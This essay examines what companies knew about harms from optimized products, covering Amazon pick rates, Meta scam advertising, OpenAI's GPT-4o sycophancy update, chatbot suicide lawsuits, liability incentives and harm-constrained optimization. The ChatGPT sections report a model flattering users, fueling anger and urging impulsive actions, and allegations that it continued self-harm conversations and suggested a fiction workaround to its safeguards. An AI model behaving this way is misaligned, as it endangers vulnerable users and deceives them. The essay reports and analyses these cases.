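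In 2022 Amazon asked Core AI, a team of its economists and engineers, to check Soteria's work. The team found that faster workers had fewer injuries. People who averaged 250 items an hour were hurt at nearly half the rate of people who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that some workers combined low skill with "frailty", an intrinsic likelihood of injury. Amazon cites this analysis as proof that Soteria was unsound, and says it never used Soteria's paper.

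Core AI acknowledged in its report that its study had a serious weakness because it could not follow individual workers over time. A picker who slowed down because of a sore shoulder, and reported it later, would look like a slow worker who then got hurt. Soteria's finding about write-ups may have the same problem, since the sore shoulder could cause both the write-up and the injury report. Neither study shows how much speed contributes to injuries.

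The dates matter more to the question of what Amazon knew. Its leaders refused the 2020 proposals because of concerns about productivity, two years before Core AI's critique, so the critique cannot explain the refusal. The critique may still mean that the refusal did less harm than the Senate HELP Committee believes.

Amazon also points out that its rate of recordable injuries fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023, while deliveries got faster. But it attributes the faster deliveries to moving stock closer to customers, so we can't tell from the trend whether picking faster hurts people.

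### Why a picker cannot sue as K.G.M. did

A picker with a damaged back usually can't bring a negligence claim against Amazon. Under American workers' compensation laws, the employer or its insurer pays for injuries at work regardless of fault, and employees generally lose the right to sue in return. Many states make an exception only for injuries that were close to deliberate, and the rule applies even to disasters. After a chemical tank burst at a paper mill and killed 11 employees, the owner argued that workers' compensation law barred a wrongful-death suit, as Law360's *Mill Co. Says It's Immune To Suit Over Deadly Tank Collapse* reports.

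The employer's knowledge therefore has little effect on what an injured worker receives. *Amazon’s workers’ comp strategy backfires in Tennessee back injury case* (Santiago, 2026) describes a ruling against Amazon in which the court found that the company had sought a zero-percent impairment rating "under the guise of care". Such a dispute is about how badly the worker is hurt, so a study like Soteria would add almost nothing to it.

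Safety regulators are better placed to use the studies, because a wilful violation is more serious than an ordinary one. Washington State issued four citations to Amazon over unsafe conditions, including one alleging that it had wilfully exposed workers to ergonomic hazards. A judge heard six weeks of testimony, some of it about Soteria, and ruled that the state had not established that the pace of work was hazardous, so evidence of what Amazon knew could not help the state. A state appeals board upheld the decision in October 2024, and the regulator planned to go to court, according to Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024).

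In December 2024, the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, settled ten ergonomics cases against Amazon that were due for trial in 2025. Amazon agreed to pay $145,000, about two minutes of profit at its 2023 rate. The US Department of Labor announced that Amazon must also assess ergonomic risks at warehouses across the country, update those assessments every year and introduce feasible controls. None of the announced terms caps the pick rate. Amazon stresses that OSHA withdrew all but one of its ergonomic citations. The two-year agreement ends in December 2026.

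The settlement did not affect a separate investigation by federal prosecutors in New York into whether Amazon had fraudulently hidden its true injury rates. Authorities may find it easier to pursue a company for what it said about a danger than for the danger itself, as in the states' case against Meta.

Some states now regulate quotas directly. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse quota violations result in fines for Auburn distribution center* (2025) announced the first citations under that state's law, with fines of just over $26,000 for the supermarket chain Safeway. New York's labor department opened an investigation into Amazon's JFK8 warehouse on Staten Island in early November 2026, according to Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*. (The foundation supports the union's campaign there.)

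### A limit that protected Meta's revenue

Meta's advertising system holds an automatic auction each time it has space for an advertisement, and it is designed to match the advertisement to the user's interests. The British consumer group Which? (2025) points out that a person who clicks on one scam can therefore see many more. This happens even though the optimizer is working as intended, because it treats a click on a scam as a sign of interest.

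On 6 November 2025 Reuters published an investigation by Jeff Horwitz, based on Meta's internal documents. The investigation is now collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam advertisements a day. These figures measure income and exposure, not how many people lost money or how much they lost. But Meta did not need a controlled experiment to know that scams harm the people who fall for them.

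Meta's software banned an advertiser only if it put the probability of fraud at 95% or higher. A company that bans advertisers whenever keeping them is expected to do more harm than removing them would choose that threshold only if it considered wrongly banning an honest business 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one (0.95 ÷ 0.05). If the software's ratings were accurate, about 90 of every 100 advertisers it rated 90% likely to be fraudulent would be frauds, and all 100 could keep buying ads.

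Meta charged suspected scammers below the threshold higher ad prices, which PPC Land calls a "penalty bid". The higher price works like a penalty in an objective when it makes a scammer lose the auction. But if the scammer pays it and wins, the user still sees the scam and Meta collects more money for it.

The team that vetted suspicious advertisers also had a guideline not to reduce Meta's revenue by more than 0.15%, according to *Facebook and Instagram are paradises for scammers, reveal Meta’s internal documents*, a summary of the Reuters report by the Brazilian site Manual do Usuário. That was about $135 million out of $90 billion in the first half of 2025.

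This constraint ran in the opposite direction from the hypothetical company's 6% cap on loss of control, because it limited how much revenue Meta's staff could give up in pursuit of safety. If scams and banned goods bring in 10% of revenue, a team that followed the guideline could remove only 1.5% of that income. Even if the true share were 3%, it could remove only 5%. (It could go further if honest advertisers bought the freed space and Meta counted their payments against the loss.)

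Reuters' documents also give the company's reasons. According to the Reuters report carried by Gulf Times, Meta planned to reduce its share of revenue from scams but worried that abrupt cuts would upset its business projections. It expected regulators to fine it up to $1 billion. It was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the riskier scam advertisements alone, enough to cover the largest expected fine in less than eight weeks. A plaintiff seeking punitive damages would want to know who read that comparison, which could be evidence of conscious disregard or a routine financial forecast.

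Meta called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" but declined to give Which? or anyone else an updated figure. It said that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by more than half in 15 months and that it had removed over 134 million such advertisements in 2025. Outsiders can't tell how much fraud is left without a current estimate of the total.

Section 230 is a strong defense against a cheated user's claims, because the scammer wrote the advertisement. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred a negligence claim over scam advertisements but not a claim that Meta had broken its promises to users to act against such advertisements. In December 2025 the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta over scam advertising, relying partly on the Reuters report. The documents should help such plaintiffs most where they contradict Meta's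 public statements about its efforts against fraud.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT with reward signals, which are scores for possible replies. Training makes replies with high scores more likely. The objective therefore shapes the model before release, whereas a feed computes a new score for every candidate post.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear.

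A made-up example shows how this can happen without anyone removing a safeguard. A frank reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.8. If thumbs ratings count for 20% of the total score, the frank reply scores higher, 0.64 to 0.56. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.62 to 0.58. The order changes once thumbs ratings make up more than a third of the total.

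Besides complimenting users, the model had also been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions", OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before the launch, some expert testers had told the company that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its standard evaluations looked good, users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and no test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI launched the update based on the favourable results. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

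A tester's sense that something is off is much weaker evidence than a finding of harm, and it would be hard to show from this remark that OpenAI knew the update was dangerous. A negligence claim would be stronger, because a plaintiff could argue that a careful company would have investigated the remark before the launch. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and such a quick reversal suggests that it had made a mistake rather than accepted the harm.

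OpenAI candidly wrote on 2 May 2025 that this kind of behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. If a later version behaves the same way and injures someone, that statement will make it hard for the company to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger.

### What the chatbot suits say OpenAI knew

The best-known chatbot suit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, concerns events before that statement. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. OpenAI released the sycophantic update two weeks later, so neither the update nor the company's account of it can show what OpenAI knew while Adam was using ChatGPT.

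The Raines rely on other evidence. They allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing before its original release in 2024 and later relaxed its rules on conversations about self-harm to keep users engaged. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nothing stopped the conversations. If no employee saw the flags, they resemble the hypothetical database of unread risk scores. Diamantis would count such data as the company's knowledge, but it would not count under ordinary imputation rules. To prove negligence, the Raines need only persuade a jury that a careful company would have acted on the flags.

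OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam had misused ChatGPT. It said its terms barred people under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent, and that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. That number could help either side, because it shows that a safeguard was operating but also suggests that the system repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversations.

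Families and users were still filing suits in late 2026. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports a claim that ChatGPT encouraged the manic thinking of a man with bipolar disorder. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more cases against OpenAI on 16 October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations, and each plaintiff will have to prove causation, as K.G.M. did.

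The claims also differ in how much they depend on the objective. A plaintiff who says that ChatGPT endorsed a delusion can point to training that rewarded agreement. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a different claim, in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. If that is true, the advice would have been dangerous whatever objective the model was trained on, and evidence about thumbs-up ratings would matter much less.

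### Whose words, and whose choice?

ChatGPT generates its own replies, so OpenAI has a weaker argument under Section 230 than Meta has for users' posts or scammers' advertisements. A chatbot company can invoke the First Amendment instead, but in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over another teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said in May 2025 that she was not prepared to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech.

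If higher courts decide that chatbot output is speech, plaintiffs will find it harder to separate design from content than they do with feeds. K.G.M. could object to endless scrolling without objecting to any video, whereas a person whom a chatbot encouraged to hurt himself is objecting to its words. He can still argue that the defect lies in training that rewards agreement with whatever a user says, but he has to use the chatbot's replies to prove it. A feed's defect may similarly lie in an objective that counts only the minutes users spend on it.

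How much the injured person contributes to the harm also varies. A warehouse picker works at the required pace or risks dismissal. A scam victim chooses to click, but only because someone else has lied. A chatbot user writes half of the conversation, so the company has more room to argue that he steered it, ignored its advice or got around its safeguards. The Raines allege that ChatGPT suggested one way around its safeguards by offering to discuss suicide for fiction. If a jury believes this, it could reasonably treat the workaround as part of the product's design.

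The argument about choice is even weaker when someone other than the user chose the product. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a suit by a North Carolina couple who say Google's chatbot Gemini drew their 13-year-old daughter into a "life-threatening obsession". She was using it on a school-issued laptop.

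## Does liability for knowledge discourage companies from looking?

In most of the disputes over feeds, warehouses and chatbots, plaintiffs and regulators have relied heavily on what the companies' own staff wrote. A lawyer advising another company might conclude that it should do less research. Whether that would save the company money depends on how courts treat a company that doesn't know what its product does.

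### The price of finding out

Suppose a new product has a 20% chance of causing $100 million of harm. Research costing $1 million would show whether it will, and if so, engineers could remove the danger for $10 million.

Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm whether or not it knew. If it does no research and leaves the product as it is, it has a 20% chance of paying $100 million, so its expected bill is $20 million. Fixing the product without checking would cost $10 million. Researching first costs $1 million plus a 20% chance of spending $10 million on the fix, an expected total of $3 million, so the company does the research. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, showed that strict liability leads companies to gather as much information as is best for society. In the example, the company bears the costs of the harm, the research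 and the fix, so it gains nothing by ignoring any of them.

If only actual knowledge creates liability, the company can avoid liability and save $3 million by not doing the research. It therefore has no financial reason to look, and its customers bear an expected $20 million of harm.

Negligence lies between these rules because it also covers what a company should have known. A company that failed to look again faces the $20 million if the injured people can win their case. If they would win only some of the time, the company's expected liability falls in proportion, and looking saves it money only if their chance of winning is above 15%.

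Now suppose the fix costs $150 million, and courts add $200 million in punitive damages when a company knew of the harm and left it in place. A company that finds the harm would pay for the fix rather than face $300 million in damages, so research now costs an expected $31 million ($1 million plus 20% of $150 million). A company that was merely careless owes only compensation, so ignorance still costs an expected $20 million.

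| Rule and cost of the fix | Without research | With research | Cheaper for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, $10 million fix | $20 million | $3 million | Research |
| Actual knowledge only, $10 million fix | Nothing | $3 million | Ignorance |
| Should have known, $150 million fix, punitive damages for known harm | $20 million | $31 million | Ignorance |

The last row is weaker evidence against punitive damages than it looks. Without them, a company that found the harm would pay the $100 million in compensation instead of fixing it. Choosing to do the research would then cost the company $21 million, still more than not looking, because the findings could not change what it did.

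Punitive damages do more harm when research would have revealed a cheap partial remedy. Suppose the research would show the company how to halve the harm for $2 million. If the company owes only compensation, it does the research, at an expected total cost of $11.4 million ($1 million for the research plus a 20% chance of paying $52 million for the remedy and the remaining harm). If a jury would add $200 million because half the harm remained, the company has to budget for the full fix again, and skipping the research is cheaper. The company then never finds the $2 million remedy, and the expected harm is $20 million instead of $10 million.

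The hypothetical feed company is closer to the first row, because switching from design A to design B costs it only about $1.2 million a year. A company that would have to give up ranking by engagement altogether is closer to the last row.

### Toxic products that nobody tested

Even under strict liability, a company can benefit from ignorance if injured people need the missing research to prove their case. A person who develops cancer twenty years after handling a chemical usually can't link the cancer to the chemical without a study, and the manufacturer is often best placed to run one. Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, has written about this problem since *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2024), she argues that companies have put off liability by controlling the science that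 plaintiffs rely on to show causation. In the example, a company that does this is trying to keep the plaintiffs' chance of winning below 15%.

Regulation can further discourage companies from looking for harm. Wagner (2004) points out that existing laws often don't require companies to assess the harm they may cause, but impose extra regulation on those that do. She adds that when the stakes are high, companies also spend money discrediting public research that suggests their activities are harmful.

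Her argument applies well to feeds, which outsiders can rarely test. Snap did almost no research on addiction, and there is much less public evidence against it than against Meta. A company may neglect such research to escape liability, or because nobody's bonus depends on it.

### Jurors and the price of a life

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over severe burns to passengers in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. The trial judge later cut this to about $1.1 billion. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, the economist Viscusi (2000) attributes the jury's award partly to the company's having compared the risk of burn injuries with the cost of changing the design.

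Viscusi tested whether jurors are harsher on a company that has weighed risks against costs. He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a description of a car accident, and varied whether the manufacturer had done such an analysis before deciding not to improve the car. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when it had. Awards also rose when the company had put a higher value on human life in its calculations, although a higher value ought to indicate greater concern for safety. Jurors may have used the company's figure as a starting point for their own.

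In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi reports that a sample of state judges assessed damages more accurately than the mock jurors and were less inclined to think that any risk at all is unacceptable. In further experiments, reported in *Punitive Damages* (2002), awards depended on how lawyers presented the company's analysis. Model instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards did not help, because the mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow them.

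In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun replied that the main result should surprise nobody after the Ford Pinto. Ford had relied on a similar analysis when it declined to make an $11 change to each car. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert criticises related work by Viscusi and the psychologist Reid Hastie on jurors' hindsight, and considers it a poor case for changing the system. A written scenario also differs from the weeks of testimony and deliberation in a real trial.

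Mock jurors who punish a company for its risk analysis may also be applying the law correctly. Punitive damages in California require conscious disregard of a danger, and an analysis that counts the expected injuries is good evidence that the company knew about it. The experiments show that jurors treat a company more harshly if it calculated the risk and went ahead than if it never calculated the risk, but they don't show how many companies stop calculating as a result.

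The finding matters for optimizers because a penalty in an objective puts a price on harm. In the hypothetical company, a penalty of half a minute per percentage point counts each additional teenager who loses control as a loss of 50 minutes of viewing a day. If an hour of viewing earns ten cents in advertising, that is about $30 a year. A plaintiff's lawyer could tell the jury that the company valued a child's self-control at $30. The lawyer could not say this about a company whose objective counted only minutes, even though it would ship design A too. Doubling the penalty would raise the figure to about $61, but the optimizer would then choose design B, so fewer teenagers would be injured and have reason to sue.

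### What Meta's researchers said about virtual reality

Two former Meta researchers told a US Senate subcommittee on 9 September 2025 that the company had prevented them from learning how its virtual-reality headsets harmed people. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) describes a survey in which 44% of headset users reported some harm in the previous three weeks. The most common was rudeness, at 39%, but 14% reported physical sexual advances. Harm caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. After these studies, Sattizahn says, Meta removed the questions about psychological and emotional harm because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. He also says Meta had outside contractors store reports of harm so that it could claim not to know what was in them.

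Cayce Savage led research on the safety of young people in virtual reality. Savage (2025) says in *Statement of Cayce Savage* that a lawyer assigned to her work told her which research she could do, and that she was told not to investigate the kinds of harm children were experiencing. She could not tell the senators what percentage of children had been harmed, because Meta had not let her find out.

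Part of Savage's account closely matches the actual-knowledge rule in COPPA, the federal children's privacy statute, which applies to a general-audience service only if the company actually knows that a user is under 13. Savage said that if Meta acknowledged its underage users, it would have to remove them and would then report fewer active users to shareholders. She testified that Meta disallowed research proposed to address the issue.

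Meta disputes all this. Its spokeswoman said, in a statement quoted in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025), that the allegation rested on a few examples "stitched together" to fit a false narrative, and that the company had no blanket prohibition on research about people under 13. A company with no blanket ban could still have refused every study that one researcher proposed, so the denial does not address her main claim.

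The testimony is direct evidence of what two researchers experienced, but much weaker evidence of why Meta imposed the restrictions. Both said the restrictions tightened after Frances Haugen leaked Facebook's research in 2021. Meta may have feared bad press and congressional hearings as much as damages, and lowering liability would do little to prevent bad press. The restrictions also didn't end all research, since Meta was still running large surveys of teenagers in 2023, when the litigation was already under way.

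### Advice to "remove" and "limit"

Company lawyers are well placed to discourage research because attorney-client privilege usually keeps their advice confidential. The privilege has an exception for advice that furthers a crime or fraud. On 23 October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court applied that exception to Meta in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

The order concerned four documents from November 2022 to July 2023, in which Meta researchers discussed what the company's lawyers had told them. In two, researchers said the lawyers wanted them to take out parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use it. The third described efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health. The fourth was about changes to a presentation for executives on harmful content teenagers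 saw. Williams wrote that the lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove," "block" and "limit" their research, while Meta was already facing lawsuits on the subject.

The judge found probable cause to believe that Meta had used legal advice to obscure its liability, and ordered it to hand over the documents. Probable cause is a low standard, and she stressed in a footnote that she had not decided whether Meta committed any crime, fraud or misconduct. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

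Two California courts reviewed the same documents and upheld attorney-client privilege. Berman (2026) explains in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* that, under the federal court's reasoning, advice to destroy evidence or alter it irreversibly would not be privileged. But Meta had kept the earlier versions of the study and the slides, so the court ordered it to produce them, which let plaintiffs compare the versions and see the changes. The state court in Los Angeles held that a lawyer's advice about the direction of future research is privileged as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice quote that ruling in support of Meta in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026).

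The business groups argue that Williams's reasoning would expose ordinary legal advice. Lawyers routinely tell employees not to write "this is negligence" in a memo when they mean that something worries them. The groups have a point, because such advice can make a document more accurate. In the hypothetical company, a lawyer might object if the researcher wrote that 8% of teenagers were "addicted", since the survey diagnosed nobody. The vice-president would still learn what the survey found if the researcher wrote instead that 8% reported losing control, but not if the lawyer had the figure removed. Removing it would only make the harm harder to act on and to prove.

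In July 2026, the District of Columbia Court of Appeals refused to overturn Williams's orders, but its refusal falls well short of agreeing with her. The court said it could step in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion, as MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) reports.

Plaintiffs can compare versions only when an earlier version exists. If a lawyer persuades a researcher to drop a question before the survey goes out, no file contains the answer, and the Los Angeles ruling protects the lawyer's advice. Plaintiffs can point out that the company never asked the question, but they may be unable to show the jury why.

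Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over the states' case against Meta, took a narrower view of the privilege in August 2026. She said an attorney's comments on ongoing research are business advice and so not protected, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She refused to impose a blanket ban on Sattizahn's testimony about Meta's lawyers, though she doubted that his work on virtual reality was relevant to Instagram and Facebook. She also said even if a lawyer's instruction to change a report is privileged, the researcher can generally testify about what the original contained.

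Plaintiffs complain that Meta claims attorney-client privilege far too often. Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in California ordered the company to review its privilege claims on 300 documents again. The plaintiffs' lawyers had pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for the privilege.

### When the insurer will not pay

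The calculation changes again if an insurer pays the damages and charges the same premium whether or not the company does research. Even under strict liability, the company then pays nothing extra for skipping the research, which would still cost $3 million. An insurer could restore the incentive to do research by charging about $20 million more to cover an untested product. But it would have to find out what testing the company had done, and the company's answers could later become evidence.

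On 27 February 2026 the Delaware Superior Court, applying California law, held that Meta's insurers need not defend it in thousands of lawsuits, because intentionally designing and operating a platform is not an accident (Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Court Holds That Insurers Have No Duty To Defend* (2026)). Judge Sheldon Rennie reasoned that harm to children from platforms deliberately designed to maximise engagement was not "mere fortuity" (Bloomberg Government's *Meta Loses Bid for Insurance in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2026)). The ruling extends to claims pleaded as negligence and affects more than 20 insurers (Reed Smith's *Insurance coverage fallout in the wake of social media addiction ruling*).

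Malone and O'Neill (2026), in *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*, call the decision potentially troubling for policyholders. A lawyer quoted by Carrier Management (2026) sees it as part of a trend in Delaware, where the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that insurers did not have to defend the Rite Aid pharmacy chain in opioid suits. The court based that ruling on a different point, that the counties suing Rite Aid sought only economic losses. Recamara (2026), in *Meta's insurers already won't defend it*, writes that by August 2026 the theory behind the Meta ruling was spreading well beyond one company.

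Less than a month after the Delaware ruling, the K.G.M. jury found Meta negligent. The two outcomes are compatible, because a company can choose an objective deliberately and be careless about how that objective affects people. But if the deliberate choice is enough to defeat the insurance, staying ignorant does not preserve a company's cover. The hypothetical company set its feed to maximise minutes on purpose, so it might lose its cover whether or not it ran the survey. It would then face the full $20 million in the example and have a good reason to spend $3 million instead. Its users would be worse off in one respect, because a small company without insurance may be unable to pay those it injures.

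### Making ignorance more expensive

In the example with the $150 million fix, suppose a jury would also add $200 million in punitive damages if it found wilful blindness. Each percentage-point increase in the chance of that finding adds $0.4 million to the expected cost of not looking. Once the chance passes 27.5%, the company is better off looking.

Punishing wilful blindness does not hide information from victims, but they have to prove that someone suspected the harm and took steps to avoid confirming it. If Sattizahn is right that Meta dropped survey questions after seeing bad answers, Meta's conduct fits that definition well. Such a case is hard to prove when the instruction to drop the questions came from a lawyer whose advice is privileged. The rule can also discourage companies from running a cheap pilot survey, because if the pilot finds a possible problem, they can no longer safely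 ignore it. If they never run the pilot, they can truthfully say they did not suspect the harm.

A duty to test, like the one in the *Borel* asbestos case, avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on what anyone suspected. But a person injured by an untested feed still has to show what a test would have found. Courts could require a company that failed to test to prove that its product did not cause the injury. Failing to test would then cost companies much more, though some would pay for illnesses their products didn't cause.

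Lin (2010) would let courts act before anyone is hurt. In *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* he proposes treating a failure to test chemicals as a public nuisance in itself, so that a plaintiff could ask a court to order the tests without showing a physical injury. Once the tests exist, people injured later can use them. (Legislatures can also simply require the research.)

### Protecting the company that looked

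Other remedies reduce the legal risk of knowing about a harm. The privilege for self-critical analysis lets an organisation withhold candid assessments of its own failings from its opponents in litigation. A federal court in Washington recognised it in 1970 for hospital meetings that reviewed patients' care. For a feed company, it could cover the survey report, the researcher's conclusions and the discussion at the launch review. It would solve the problem of the $2 million partial remedy, because the company could look for one without giving plaintiffs a reason to seek punitive damages.

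Shielding internal research from disclosure would seriously hurt victims. Without Meta's internal research, the plaintiffs in the social media cases would have had very little evidence of what the company knew. A company protected from disclosure could also find a harm and not fix it. If the fix costs $10 million and the harm amounts to $100 million, the company can expect to save money by doing nothing whenever plaintiffs have less than a one-in-ten chance of proving their case without the research.

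Courts have mostly rejected that bargain. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply the privilege to a shipowner's routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies have other good reasons to conduct them, above all to avoid accidents and the lawsuits that follow. This reasoning fits the first row of the table, where the fix is cheap and the company pays for harm regardless. It is less convincing when the fix would cost more than the damages.

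Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a company makes its product safer after someone is injured, the injured person can't use the change to prove negligence, a design defect or the need for a warning. They can still use it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company denies it. Suppose a teenager loses control under design A in April and the hypothetical company switches to B in May. In federal court, the teenager couldn't use the switch to prove that A was defective, but could still use the March survey, because the rule doesn't cover research. The rule therefore removes a reason to delay a fix without reducing the legal risk of looking for the problem. It also covers only changes made after the injury, so a change made in February would get no protection, and an operator that updates its feed every week is always making changes before somebody's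 injury. California's version of the rule protects companies less, because the state's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that it doesn't apply to strict liability.

Aviation regulators protect people who report dangers. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes the names and publishes what happened. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. Crimes and accidents are excluded. Other airlines learn about the hazard, but a passenger who reads the report can't tell which airline or crew it came from.

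A researcher at a feed company could send the 8% and 5% figures to a similar body. But pilots' reports are anonymous partly because many flights resemble one another, while only a few companies run large feeds. A report about a feature that counts consecutive days of messages would identify Snap.

A separate aviation rule may be easier to copy. Federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of damages suits, but plaintiffs can use its investigators' factual reports. A comparable rule for company research would let jurors see the survey questions, the number of teenagers surveyed and the results for each design, but not the staff's opinions about them. Researchers could then write frankly about what they thought a result meant. But victims would lose some of their evidence of what people inside the company believed, such as the remark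 "IG is a drug".

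## How is a harm finding turned into a constraint, and at what cost?

A company can keep its survey, protect the researchers who ran it and still show teenagers the same feed. To change the feed, engineers need the finding as a number that the optimizer can use. Let V be the value the company wants, such as average minutes of viewing a day, and H the harm it expects, such as the percentage of teenagers who lose control over their use. The engineers then look for the settings that

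maximise V, subject to H ≤ c

where c is the most harm the company will accept. The cap in the two-design example was a constraint of this kind, but a real feed has far too many possible settings for anyone to list them in a table.

### The price of harm

Engineers often solve such a problem by turning the constraint into a penalty:

maximise V − λ(H − c)

The symbol λ (lambda) stands for the penalty on harm, measured here in minutes of viewing per percentage point. A penalty that is too low leaves the harm in place, as the half-minute penalty did with design A, and one that is too high reduces viewing more than the limit requires.

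Suppose the hypothetical company has a dial from 0 to 10 that controls how strongly the feed favours videos that keep people up late. At setting x, teenagers watch for 45 + x − 0.05x² minutes a day, and (3 + 0.5x)% of them lose control. With no limit, the optimizer sets the dial to 10, which gives 50 minutes and 8%. Limiting the share who lose control to 5% lowers the dial to 4 and viewing to 48.2 minutes.

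Near that setting, turning the dial up adds 0.6 minutes of viewing and 0.5 percentage points of harm per unit. Allowing one more point of harm would therefore add about 1.2 minutes of viewing, which is the correct λ. This is twice the average viewing lost per point of harm removed under the limit (1.8 minutes for three points), because later reductions in harm take away more viewing than the first ones. Tightening the limit from 5% to 4% would take away another 1.4 minutes.

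Nobody knows the right λ for a real feed in advance, so engineers let software find it. *LWGR* (2026), which describes a recommender system, gives an update rule that in this notation is

new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + η(H − c)

where η (eta) is the size of the step. The price rises while harm is above the limit and falls while harm is below it. It never drops below zero, since a negative price would reward harm. With a step of 0.2, the company's dial would move like this:

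| Round | λ | Teenagers who lose control | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8% | 50 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 6.5% | 49.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 5.75% | 49.0 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 5.4% | 48.6 |
| Eventually | 1.2 | 5% | 48.2 |

The method also works for chatbots. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes training in which one model scores how helpful a reply is, another scores how harmful it is, and the software adjusts how much weight harm gets relative to helpfulness.

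Setting the penalty λ by hand and keeping it fixed is risky. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports tests of fixed penalties on a simulated robot. The robot far exceeded its safety limit with a penalty of 1, while with a penalty of 5 it stayed within the limit but never learned to earn any reward.

Even a well-chosen weight can become wrong when engineers change something else. *ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes software at YouTube that recalculates such weights regularly, for example every day. In a live experiment, the researchers changed the ranking model in a way they knew would lower a secondary measure. The measure fell by 13.4% with a fixed weight, but by only 2.25% when the software reset the weight. The paper calls the measure "a video property" and does not say whether it relates to harm. Still, YouTube can evidently hold a second goal close to a floor while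 it maximises the first.

### From a survey answer to a rule

Each round in the table needs a new measurement of harm. With a six-month survey each time, four rounds would take two years, so the company needs a faster signal.

Someone first has to define the harm narrowly. At a workshop run by Cunningham and colleagues, one platform said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but could hardly change teenagers' general well-being. "Stayed in the app an hour longer than I meant to, at least three nights this week" is easier to act on than "lost control". The wording matters because people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry and whether it would make other people angry.

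Data scientists then look for behaviour that predicts the answer. For loss of control, this might be reopening the app within a minute of closing it, or dismissing a bedtime reminder. Platforms already make similar predictions for individual posts by asking a small sample of users whether a post was worth their time, then training a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used surveys of this kind. One reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation. Predictions this weak can still improve a feed, because random errors tend to cancel out over many posts, but they are a poor basis for a decision about one teenager.

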